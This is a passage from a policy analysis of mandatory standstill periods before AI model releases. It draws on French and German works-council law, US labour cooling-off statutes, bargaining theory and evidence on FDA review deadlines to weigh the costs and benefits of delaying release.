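The National Native Title Council, which represents native title organisations, welcomed the findings but wants redress for the past. Its *Landmark new ALRC report exposes Traditional Owners have been shortchanged* (2026) claims that governments owe traditional owners tens of billions of dollars. The Minerals Council called the commission's approach "new and untested" and would prefer changes within the existing system.

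### Who could bargain with an AI developer

Under native title law, the affected party is identifiable because a mine has a location. The land has boundaries, the register shows which group claims it, and an agreement with a registered claimant binds everyone in the claim group. AI releases have no equivalent boundaries, register or representative who can bind everyone affected. A model that writes attacks on widely used software might endanger a hospital in Ohio, a water company in Kent and a volunteer programmer in Brazil, none of whom know about the others or the model.

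The software's maintainers would be the easiest to find. If a developer's tests show that its model can break into a particular program, that program's maintainers are usually known. They also have a specific goal in bargaining, which is to get enough time to repair the flaw before the public gets the model. Hospitals, banks and power companies could negotiate through industry associations. Employees are easier to organise than software users, since their employer knows who they are and they may already have a union.

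A legislature could let such organisations register in advance, because the three months that Australian groups have to file a claim would not fit within a 60-day standstill. But an association of hospitals can't normally sign away the rights of every hospital, let alone of the patients. A developer might offer the registered organisations money or free access to the model, and they might accept terms that left everyone else exposed to its risks. The organisations would also need to know what the model can do in order to bargain, but telling thousands of them about unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

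If each organisation also had a veto, one of them could block a release that all the others accepted. Arbitration prevents this in Australia, but it also weakens the bargaining position of the groups with the best reasons to refuse. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, everyone would be an affected party, and only a public authority could plausibly bargain for them.

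## Consulting employees before new technology, and cooling-off periods before strikes

Unlike the people endangered by an AI release, employees often have elected representatives who can bargain for all of them. In France and Germany, these representatives can already delay the introduction of AI at work. A French employer must ask for their opinion and wait for it, while a German employer needs their agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff. In the United States, two federal statutes can postpone a strike for weeks while unions and employers keep negotiating. Their long record gives some idea of whether a compulsory wait produces agreements.

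### The works council's opinion in France

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council, the *comité social et économique*, before certain decisions, including introducing new technologies and making major changes to working conditions. This requirement comes from article L.2312-8 of the Labour Code, which Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) quotes in full. The employer must supply precise written information and give reasons for its response to the council's opinion, which it doesn't have to follow.

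The council can't delay a project for long. Unless the two sides have agreed on other time limits, it has one month to respond, or two if it brings in an expert, according to French Business Law's *Article R2312-6 of the French Labour Code*. The limit is three months if the consultation takes place at both company and local level and experts report in it. If the council hasn't responded by the deadline, the law treats it as having given a negative opinion, and the employer may go ahead. If a company presents an AI scheduling tool on 1 March and the council appoints an expert, the company must wait until 1 May, but it can then introduce the tool even if every council member opposes it.

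A council that lacks information can ask a judge to order the employer to provide it. The request doesn't by itself pause the consultation period, but the judge may extend the period if the council had particular difficulty getting the information.

Judges can't extend every consultation. The online media company Konbini planned to dismiss nine employees in October 2024, and its council appointed an expert, which the company challenged in court. A Paris judge cancelled the expert's appointment but gave the council another 18 days to respond. Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), a ruling by France's highest civil court, overturned the extra time. The law provides for no expert when a company dismisses fewer than ten people, so the month had simply run out on 22 November 2024. (A challenge to an expert does normally suspend the period.)

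### The Nanterre order of February 2025

In January 2024 a company told its works council that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The council repeatedly asked for a formal consultation. The company thought it only had to inform the council, and it didn't open a consultation until late September, three months after the council sued. In November the council returned to court and asked for the tools to be suspended, because employees were already using them.

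The company replied that it was only running a pilot. On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, rejected this argument and suspended the tools until the consultation ended. According to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the judge held that the pilot went beyond the testing needed to prepare a proposal and was already a first use of the tools. Some of the tools had been in service for several months.

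Refusing the consultation delayed the company far longer than holding it would have. A consultation that began in January 2024 would normally have ended by the end of March, even with an expert involved, but the company was still waiting 13 months after it announced the project.

### Later French rulings

| Ruling | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Créteil, 15 July 2025 | Generative AI at a press group | Suspended |
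| Paris, 2 September 2025 | AI platform at France Télévisions | Suspended |
| Paris, 2 September 2025 | New version of a personnel chatbot at France Télévisions | No consultation needed |
| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 | Two skills databases at CS Group France | Suspended |
| Paris, 10 February 2026 | Four-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot 365 | No consultation needed |

The Créteil order was the first to rely expressly on the words "new technologies" in the Labour Code, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*. The publisher Infopro Digital had argued that generative AI wasn't a new technology. The judge disagreed and ordered the company to switch off its AI tools or pay €1,000 a day, according to the journalists' union SNJ.

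France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, had a more sympathetic case. It noticed employees using outside AI services on work computers, so it built MedIAGen, a platform that gave them access to such services while protecting company data. About 800 people had used it since the spring of 2024, and the company wanted to offer it to everyone. Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) suspended the rollout, on penalty of €1,500 a day for up to six months. The judge accepted that nobody yet knew exactly how the platform would affect jobs, but thought its possible effects on the organisation of work were enough to require a consultation.

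The same order let the broadcaster keep a new version of the chatbot that answers employees' questions about leave and other personnel matters. The broadcaster had replaced the chatbot's older language technology with a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. But the council had already given its opinion on the original chatbot in 2022, and the judge found that the upgrade added only topics and documents, with no new function likely to affect employees.

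The court in Nanterre required CS Group France, an information technology company with 2,241 employees, to hold a consultation on two replacements for its skills database, even though the old database already used AI. The main reason was that the company would use the new tools differently. Two business units had used the old software to produce CVs, whereas the new tools would cover all employees and inform annual reviews, assignments and training. The penalty for going ahead without the consultation was €500 a day for up to 90 days. A company of that size could probably afford the maximum of €45,000.

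The Copilot trial involved volunteers and had a fixed end. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* reports that the judge considered consultation premature because the company had not yet decided whether to adopt the tool. It adds that a council could insist on consultation if a trial went on so long that the tool had in effect been adopted.

All these rulings are interim orders by lower courts, so higher courts may set different limits. Employers mainly object to having to consult over vague risks. In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, the law professor Grégoire Loiseau argues that a council should have to identify a foreseeable effect on employees before it can force a consultation, and that the Paris judge required only a suspicion. He also thinks a judge should suspend a tool only if the company could still change it in response to the council's opinion, because every suspension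 has a downside.

His first test is hard to apply to AI because a council often can't identify a tool's effects until it has seen the documents that a consultation would give it. His second test is more reasonable, and a hosted AI tool would usually pass it, since a company can change who uses the tool and what managers see without starting again. The orders show that French courts will enforce the wait, but the courts issued them before the consultations ended, so they offer no evidence on whether the councils' opinions led to better tools.

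### The right to agree in Germany

German works councils have a stronger right, but it covers fewer tools. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical equipment designed to monitor employees' conduct or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed" broadly, so equipment that can record such information counts even if the employer doesn't intend to use the information. The rule therefore covers much workplace software, since most of it keeps some record of who did what.

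If the two sides can't agree, either may take the matter to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on a neutral chair or have a labour court appoint one. The chair votes only in a second round, held if the members' first vote produces no majority. The board's decision then takes the place of an agreement, much as an arbitrator's would, although a court can set it aside if the board exceeded its discretion.

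Suppose a German insurer wants to give 500 employees an AI assistant that stores their questions. The works council asks the insurer to delete the records after 30 days and to keep managers from seeing any individual's use. The insurer wants to keep the records for a year. Until the two sides agree or a conciliation board decides, the insurer can't lawfully introduce the assistant, and if the insurer tries, the council can ask a court to stop it. The board must start work promptly, but the Works Constitution Act sets no deadline for it to finish.

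A January 2024 case in Hamburg showed the limits of this right. A global maker of medical technology encouraged its employees to try ChatGPT and similar tools, and published guidelines for their use. Participation was voluntary, and employees had to use private accounts at their own expense, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The works council sought an urgent order to ban the tools and remove the guidelines from the company's intranet.

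The Hamburg Labour Court refused the council's request on 16 January. Bird & Bird report that the court saw no risk of surveillance, because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser. The employer could not see what employees typed, although the provider could. According to LexBlog, the court also rejected the council's claims based on its rights over workplace conduct and health protection, two other matters listed in section 87.

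An employer that provides its own AI system can't count on the same result. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) summarises the ruling as applying where the employer supplies no AI infrastructure of its own and only sets rules for voluntary use of private accounts. This gives employers an incentive to rely on private accounts, which avoid the need for the council's agreement but protect confidential data poorly. The Paris court suspended the platform that France Télévisions had built to protect such data.

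### An opinion or a veto

| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | New technology that may affect employees | Technology that can monitor conduct or performance |
| What the council can do | Give an opinion and appoint an expert | Withhold its agreement |
| Time limit | One to three months, unless the parties agree otherwise | None |
| If the two sides disagree | The employer may go ahead | The conciliation board decides |

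A French council can delay a project and publicly criticise it, but an employer in no hurry can consult the council and change nothing. A German council can obtain concessions because the employer needs its agreement or the board's decision. It can also withhold agreement on one matter to gain leverage on another, which employers dislike. In standstill terms, France has a short waiting period, after which the employer may proceed by default. Germany has a negotiation period with no fixed end, and the employer may not proceed until the council agrees or the board rules.

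Both laws apply to internal deployment, unlike a standstill tied to public release. An AI developer with staff in Paris or Munich may have to involve its works council before giving them a new model to use. But the council's rights exist to protect employees' jobs, health and privacy, so it has little reason to object to a model that is excellent at writing attack code but does not affect working conditions.

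### The 80-day injunction

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets the US president intervene when a strike or lockout (in which an employer stops employees from working) threatens national health or safety. The president appoints a board of inquiry to report on the dispute and can then have the attorney general ask a federal court for an injunction against the strike or lockout. If the court grants it, work resumes on the existing terms for 80 days.

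During this time the parties must "make every effort to adjust and settle their differences", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The UPS-Teamsters Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley’s National Emergency Provisions*. Neither side has to accept any proposal. If they have not agreed after 60 days, the board reports on both sides' positions, the employer makes a final offer, and the employees vote on it by the 75th day. If they reject it, the injunction ends and the union may strike. The president then reports to Congress.

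Transport Topics' *Why Biden Says He Won't Invoke Taft-Hartley in Port Strike* reports that presidents had used the procedure 37 times by October 2024, and that the parties worked out their differences in about half of these cases. The vote on the final offer has seldom helped, because employees have usually rejected it. In 1948 West Coast dockworkers boycotted the vote, and nobody cast a ballot.

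A rate of one half is respectable for disputes serious enough to reach the president. But most strikes eventually end in an agreement, and nobody can know how these would have ended without an injunction. Some disputes outlasted the injunction, as when West Coast dockworkers went on strike in July 1971, returned to work under an injunction in October, and struck again in January 1972 after it expired.

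The most recent use, in 2002, also involved the West Coast ports. Shipping companies and terminal operators wanted to introduce scanners and other technology that would replace the work of about 400 clerks. They accused dockworkers of deliberately working slowly, and locked out about 10,500 of them at 29 ports. After ten days President George W. Bush obtained a court order reopening the ports. The order did not end the dispute, and the employers soon complained that the slow working had resumed.

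The two sides reached a deal on 23 November 2002, over a month before the 80 days were due to end. The union accepted the new technology in return for job guarantees for the existing clerks and better pensions. This is probably the best example of a cooling-off period working as intended, although a federal mediator was also involved and both sides had just seen how expensive a closure was.

When dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck on 1 October 2024, President Joe Biden refused to use the act. The strike ended after three days with an agreement on wages. The two sides then extended their old contract to 15 January 2025 so that they could negotiate over automation. The extension was in effect a voluntary waiting period, and it produced an agreement a week before the deadline without a court order.

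Critics object that an injunction favours the employer. A union's strength often depends on timing, such as a port strike just before the Christmas shopping season, and 80 days may be long enough to move the goods. *Death by Lethal Injunction*, a law review article by LeRoy and Johnson, describes the right to strike as moribund and opens with Justice William O. Douglas's warning against courts that merely stamp the attorney general's papers. The act does at least require a judge to approve the injunction, a protection that Anthropic didn't have when the Commerce Department restricted its models.

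### The long route to a railway strike

Railways and airlines have their own statute, the Railway Labor Act of 1926, which makes the parties wait much longer. Their contracts don't expire, so the old terms stay in force while the two sides negotiate new ones. Neither side may strike, lock out workers or change the disputed terms until both have completed every step the Act requires.

| Step | Length |
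|---|---|
| Direct talks | No limit |
| Mediation by the National Mediation Board, a federal agency | No limit |
| Cooling-off after one side refuses arbitration | 30 days |
| Investigation by a presidential emergency board | Usually 30 days |
| Cooling-off after the board's report | 30 days |

The mediators decide when talks have failed, so they can keep the parties negotiating for months or years. Once talks have failed, they must offer arbitration, which either side can refuse. The last two steps apply only if the president appoints an emergency board, usually because a strike would deprive part of the country of essential transport. According to the National Mediation Board's *Presidential Emergency Board Overview*, appointing a board generally delays a strike by 60 days. The emergency board recommends terms for a settlement, but neither side has to accept them.

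Presidents have used these boards far more often than the Taft-Hartley injunction. Biden appointed the 250th in July 2022. No equally simple count shows how the disputes ended, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for employers, counted 18 interventions by Congress in railway disputes up to November 2022. Some of these only extended the waiting period. In a 1994 dispute at the Soo Line, a railway in the Midwest, Congress imposed four extra months, and the parties reached a voluntary agreement within that time.

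The Congressional Research Service (2023) wrote that Congress had never intervened in a dispute under Taft-Hartley's emergency provisions. A partial exception came in February 1972, when Congress passed a resolution to send the West Coast dock strike to arbitration, although the two sides had already reached a deal.

### The 2022 rail dispute

Twelve unions and the main freight railways had been negotiating over pay, hours and benefits for more than two years when mediation failed in June 2022. President Biden's emergency board prevented a strike in July. In August the board recommended a 24% pay rise over five years, but not the paid sick leave the unions wanted. Negotiators announced a tentative agreement on 15 September. The final cooling-off period was due to end early the next day.

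The members of four unions then voted against it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Railway Labor Act and Congressional Action* (2023). Their leaders agreed to hold off strikes until 9 December while talks continued. But Congress passed a law imposing a settlement based on the board's recommendations, and Biden signed it on 2 December. The House also passed a separate measure giving workers seven days of sick leave, but it failed in the Senate.

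The waiting periods achieved their main purpose of keeping the trains running throughout, but were less successful at producing an agreement that everyone accepted. Eight unions ratified the deal, Congress imposed its terms on the other four, and railways did not begin granting sick leave until 2023, one company at a time.

### When the serious offers arrive

Labour relations scholars have long argued that a fixed cooling-off period encourages the parties to hold back their best offers until near the end. An early concession becomes the starting point for the other side's next demand, while the same concession made just before the deadline may close the deal.

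An emergency board can discourage compromise. If the railways offer a 15% raise and the unions ask for 35%, both may expect the board to recommend something near the middle. If the railways increase their offer to 20% before the board reports, it will probably recommend a larger raise. After the report, whichever side prefers the recommendations has a reason to stop bargaining and wait for Congress to impose them. The railways could realistically hope for this in 2022, because Congress had ended a national rail strike within a day in 1991.

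The cases fit this account only partly. The 2022 agreement came within hours of the deadline, after more than two years of talks. But the 2002 port deal came well before its deadline, and the 1959 steel strike was settled about three weeks before the 80 days ran out. A Taft-Hartley board can only report the facts, so the steel and port employers had no recommendation to hope for, which may explain why they settled further ahead of their deadlines. However, these are only three disputes, in very different industries, and the 1959 settlement owed a good deal to pressure from Vice President Richard Nixon.

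### How far the comparison with AI goes

Both American statutes preserve an existing contract. While the parties wait, the ports stay open and the workers draw their old pay. Each side also knows that when the period ends, the union can strike and the employer can lock its workers out. A hospital and an AI developer usually have no contract over an unreleased model, and if the developer is free to release it on day 61, the hospital has no threat comparable to a strike. Half of the Taft-Hartley disputes ended in a settlement, but because of these differences, that rate is a poor guide to how often a hospital and a developer would agree.

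Like a railway and its unions, a regulator and a large developer will have to deal with each other again over the next model. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic made concessions partly to stay on workable terms with officials. A volunteer who maintains software may deal with a developer only once, so neither has much reason to build a reputation for fairness.

The railway rule against changing disputed terms during the wait could apply quite directly to AI. A statute could forbid a developer to expand its internal use of a model under review, so that it couldn't gain from the model while others waited. The ban would need an exception for testing and repairs. An independent report partway through the period also seems worth copying. The 2022 board's proposals weren't binding, yet they became the basis of the tentative agreement and the law, which suggests that a credible outsider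 can narrow a dispute even without the power to decide it.

A release rule would face the same arguments about trials and updates that arose in the French cases. A limited trial with volunteers is a sensible way to learn about a tool, but the Nanterre company's pilot had lasted for months. A developer could likewise call a staged release to thousands of customers a test unless the law limited its length and the number of users. Updates are a harder problem. The judge in the France Télévisions case excused the chatbot upgrade because it would change little for employees. That approach suits workplace law, but an updated model can look the same to its users and still be much better at finding security flaws, so an AI regulator would have to test its capabilities.

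The rail dispute also shows a risk in negotiating with associations. Union leaders signed the September agreement, but members of four unions rejected it. If an association of hospitals or software companies needed its members to approve negotiated conditions, the vote could easily take longer than the time left in a 60-day window. Without a vote, members might not learn the terms until the model was already public.

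## What delay costs and how a deadline shapes bargaining

Whether a wait of 30 or 60 days is worth imposing on an AI developer depends on what people can find and repair in that time, and on what the delay costs. A standstill is worth its cost when

p × f × H > c × D

p is the chance that the review finds a serious flaw that would otherwise have reached the public, H is the harm the flaw would have done, and f is the share of that harm that people can prevent once the flaw is found. c is the cost of a day's delay, and D is the number of days.

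Suppose a day's delay costs $50 million, so a 30-day wait costs $1.5 billion. If the flaw would do $50 billion of harm, the wait is worth its cost only if p × f, the chance of finding the flaw times the share of the harm a repair would prevent, exceeds 3%. A 6% chance of finding the flaw and a repair that prevents half the harm would just reach that threshold. The table varies the inputs, all of which are illustrative.

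| Cost per day | Days | Harm | Total cost | p × f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 30 | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| $50 million | 60 | $50 billion | $3 billion | 6% |
| $10 million | 30 | $50 billion | $300 million | 0.6% |
| $50 million | 30 | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | 30% |
| $50 million | 30 | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | 150%, which is impossible |
| $50 million | 30 | $1 trillion | $1.5 billion | 0.15% |

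H is the average harm expected from the flaw, not the worst case. If an attack could do $50 billion of damage but has a one in ten chance of happening, H is $5 billion and the threshold rises to 30%. The chance p is also an average, over every model that has to wait, so a trigger that catches many harmless models lowers p.

A window can pass this test and still be too long. Suppose 30 days of testing finds a serious flaw in 10% of models, 60 days finds one in 13%, and finding a flaw prevents half of the $50 billion harm. The first month prevents $2.5 billion in expected harm and costs $1.5 billion. The second month costs the same but prevents only another $750 million, although the full 60 days still prevent slightly more harm than they cost.

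The evidence is much better for the costs of delay than for its benefits. A statute fixes D, apart from any pauses, and company revenues give a rough estimate of c. The evidence for p is only a few cases. Amazon's quick discovery of the Fable 5 jailbreak shows that new testers can find what others have missed, but one case can't show how often they do. Anthropic's repair suggests that f is high, at least until someone finds another technique. H is the least certain, and it may have been close to zero for that jailbreak if weaker models could already do the same.

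### What a day's delay costs

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day. Delaying one new model would cost the company far less, because its older models stay on sale. If the new model would have raised sales by 10% from its first day, the delay would cost about $18 million a day. The example's $50 million a day would require a 28% rise, so it is probably high for a single developer.

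Some of that revenue isn't lost to society, because customers may spend the money on a rival's model, or on the same model a month later. But revenue leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay. Only the improvement over the model they already have counts. If that improvement would have saved ten million people five minutes of work a day, and their time is worth $30 an hour, the delay costs them another $25 million a day. (These numbers are invented, and there seems to be no good estimate of the real ones.) Delaying a launch also doesn't disrupt customers the way the June 2026 suspension did, because nobody has built anything on the new model yet.

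Delay may hurt defenders more than ordinary users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 high- and critical-severity software flaws in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws before its public release. The figures don't show how many of the flaws AI found, or how many of them criminals would have used. Still, keeping such a model from defenders for 60 days could leave many flaws unfixed. A standstill that allows a staged release to defenders avoids most of this harm.

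### The lost lead and the argument about China

Leads in AI are short. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times after February 2024. The index combines the results of many tests, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A company that had to wait 30 days while its rivals did not could lose more than half of a seven-week lead, and a 60-day wait could use up all of it.

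If every developer has to wait, they will release their models in roughly the same order as before. The delays don't add up, because a company can work on its next model while the current one is under review. With a 30-day wait, its tenth model would reach the public about 30 days late rather than 300. Delay could still slow development indirectly, since sales fund research and engineers learn what to fix from users' complaints.

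Opponents of compulsory review argue that Chinese developers, who would not have to wait, would catch up. The best available measure of their distance behind is the lag of open-weight models, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. A 30-day standstill would take up a quarter of that four-month lead, and a 60-day standstill would take up half.

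The lead looks safer when measured in points. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 60 days of progress is about 2.3 points, less than a third of the 8-point gap, and the full gap is nearly seven months of progress. The two measures differ partly because progress comes in jumps, and the date on which an open model catches up depends on which closed model it passes. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It warned that testers often run open models through outside providers, whose poorer service may make the models look worse than they are.

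In cyber capabilities, which matter most for the American bills, open models were six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leading open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

A standstill tied to release shortens the American lead in the models customers can buy. It has much less effect on the lead in the models American laboratories can build, and government agencies would have the model during the review. Competition with China is therefore a stronger argument against pausing training than against delaying release. But the commercial loss could last longer than the delay. Cloutier and colleagues consider the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, and customers who switch to them may not return.

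The lag also limits how long waiting is useful. If anyone can download a comparable attack-writing model in six or seven months, holding back a hosted one for a year would achieve little against criminals. It makes more sense to use those six or seven months for repairs.

### Time to repair software

Security researchers already use fixed periods of this kind. Project Zero, a team at Google, reports a flaw privately to the company that makes the software and publishes the details after 90 days even if no fix exists. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes on reports from other researchers, usually allows 45 days.

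Project Zero reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. At that speed, a typical flaw reported on the first day of a 30-day standstill would stay unfixed until about three weeks after the model's release. With a 60-day standstill, the fix would be ready about a week before release, though many users would not have installed it by then. Project Zero mostly examines the products of large companies with their own security staff. A volunteer who maintains a program alone, or a small hospital supplier, may need much longer, especially if an AI model has found dozens of flaws at once.

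A second month can therefore be worth more than the first, even if testers find little that is new. Suppose the chance of finding a serious flaw stays at 10%, but 30 days let software makers prevent only 20% of the $50 billion harm, while 60 days let them prevent 70%. The shorter window prevents an expected $1 billion in harm and costs $1.5 billion. The longer one prevents $3.5 billion and costs $3 billion. If the benefit comes mainly from repairs, a 30-day window might be the worst choice, because it delays the release without leaving enough time for most of them.

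A firm publication date also pushes software makers to hurry, because customers will blame them if the flaw becomes public before it is fixed. A release date that everyone expects to slip would put less pressure on them.

### Bargaining when delay hurts one side more

How much each side loses from delay also affects the terms they agree on. Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) analyses two parties dividing a fixed gain. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each side has a discount factor that measures its patience. With a factor of 0.99, a given share loses 1% of its value with every round of delay.

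Call the first proposer's share x, and call y the share that the other side would keep if it were proposing. The other side can reject an offer and get y one round later, which is worth d2 × y to it now. The first proposer has to offer that much and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d2·y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1·x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

The following shares assume that the developer proposes first.

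| Developer's factor (d1) | Regulator's factor (d2) | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 92% |

A small difference in patience has a large effect on the split. A discount factor of 0.90 is plausible if the two sides exchange offers every week, though it would be absurd if they did so every day. A developer that expects its lead to last seven weeks loses about a seventh of it with each week of talks. Officials don't lose money this way, so they can usually wait longer.

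Rubinstein also considered a version in which each round costs each side a fixed sum. If the first proposer has the lower cost, it gets the whole pie. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost. A developer that proposes first and loses $50 million a round, against a regulator losing $1 million, would keep $1 million, however large the pie. The result is too extreme to use as a forecast, but it helps explain why Anthropic made so many promises in June 2026, when it was losing sales every day and the government had no deadline.

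The bargaining model assumes that both sides know exactly how patient the other is, and predicts that they agree at once. Real negotiations over mergers and mines take months, perhaps partly because of what each side gets while they disagree. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) lets the two sides' actions determine their payoffs during the talks, and finds that rational, fully informed parties could then delay for a long time. A developer that profits from using its new AI system internally has less reason to settle quickly than one that must leave the system idle.

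### How the default outcome moves the bargain

Suppose that an immediate release is worth $5 billion to a developer, each day of delay reduces that value by $50 million, and the regulator may end a 60-day standstill early in return for safeguards. If the default outcome allows release on day 61, the developer will accept safeguards only if they cost less than the delay they avoid. If the default is prohibition, the developer could lose the release's entire remaining value by failing to reach an agreement.

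| Day of the talks | Most the developer would give up if it may release on day 61 | Most it would give up if release stays forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 30 | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 55 | $250 million | $2.25 billion |

These amounts are ceilings, and the parties would probably settle well below them. The table also leaves out the regulator's other powers. A developer might accept expensive safeguards on day 55 to avoid an emergency order on day 70, or to stay on good terms with the regulator before its next launch.

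If the developer may release the system once the waiting period ends, officials can bargain only by offering to end the wait early. That offer has little value by the last week, so they need to make their requests early. If release stays prohibited until officials approve it, they can hold out for concessions, including some that have little to do with the risk. Consistent with this, orders imposing conditions under American chemicals law became much more common after Congress switched the default to prohibition in 2016, though Congress changed other rules at the same time.

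Each side can exploit delay. A developer with a favourable default can wait until a week before the deadline to send thousands of pages. It might also announce a launch date and sign up customers before the review ends. In Rubinstein's model this would be a mistake, because the developer then loses more by waiting, but in politics it can work, since customers who have planned for the launch will complain to the regulator. Officials can stop the clock by requesting more information, particularly if they dislike the company but have no evidence to justify a refusal.

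Competitors also have a motive to delay a release. Each day a new model is held back, the current leader can keep selling the best one. A rival that took part as an affected party, perhaps because it also runs hospital software, could keep raising new objections. Some might well be sound, so officials couldn't simply ignore them.

### The gains from faster drug review

Drug approval offers the best evidence on the benefits of faster reviews and on how deadlines affect the quality of decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees for reviews, and the FDA committed to deciding 90% of applications within a time limit. The limit was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for most others, with the 12-month limit falling to 10 months after 1997. If the FDA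 missed a deadline, the drug still couldn't be sold, but the agency risked losing fees that paid for its staff.

KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) uses drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals to estimate the value of this faster review. It estimates that producers gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion, a combined gain equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

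They compared this with a loss of at most 56,000 life-years. They called that figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every safety withdrawal to the 1992 act and assumed that nobody had benefited from the withdrawn drugs. Another paper by Philipson and Sun estimated the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $16.6 billion.

The estimate of harm is the weak part, because it relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies chose to report. Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004, suggests how much such reports can miss. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of these patients died, even the lower figure means about 38,700 deaths. The "upper bound" of 56,000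 life-years would allow only 17 months for each of those deaths, even if it covered no other harm.

An FDA official dismissed Graham's figures as the product of a mathematical model, and the agency might have approved Vioxx even without a deadline. But if Graham was even roughly right, one mistake outweighed all the gains Philipson and colleagues calculated. AI reviews could have the same pattern, with small gains from most quick releases and an enormous loss from a rare one.

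The effect of the deadlines is also hard to separate from that of the fees, which paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Without the extra staff, the deadlines might have sped up reviews less or led to worse decisions.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) looked for signs of rushed decisions by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. It checked which ones later needed a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or came off the market for safety reasons. It originally reported such problems for 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

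The FDA objected that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the agency's drug centre, added that it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed several too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

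These percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so moving a few drugs between the groups would change the result noticeably. The two sides evidently disagreed about how to group the drugs, since only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's data fell just before a deadline, far from Throckmorton's "vast majority".

A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), examined the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. Once the six-month deadline for priority drugs applied, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four. The approval rate fell sharply after the deadline. For ordinary drugs, the approval rate peaked in month 12 under the first deadline and in month 10 after Congress shortened it. There was no such peak before 1992. This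 is strong evidence that deadlines change when officials decide.

The paper's safety analysis covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The FDA's advisory committee records suggested this was because officials had too little time at the end to work out warnings and plans for managing the risks.

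In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that Carpenter's paper contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and added more controls, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he wasn't a neutral critic, but Carpenter had already had to correct his earlier data once. It remains uncertain whether the well-established bunching of approvals causes harm.

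Later research found similar bunching where no formal deadline applied. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) studied approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than double the average for other months, and approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had more serious side effects, including deaths, even after allowing for disease, market size and priority status. The study found no sign that companies timed their applications to get an easier review.

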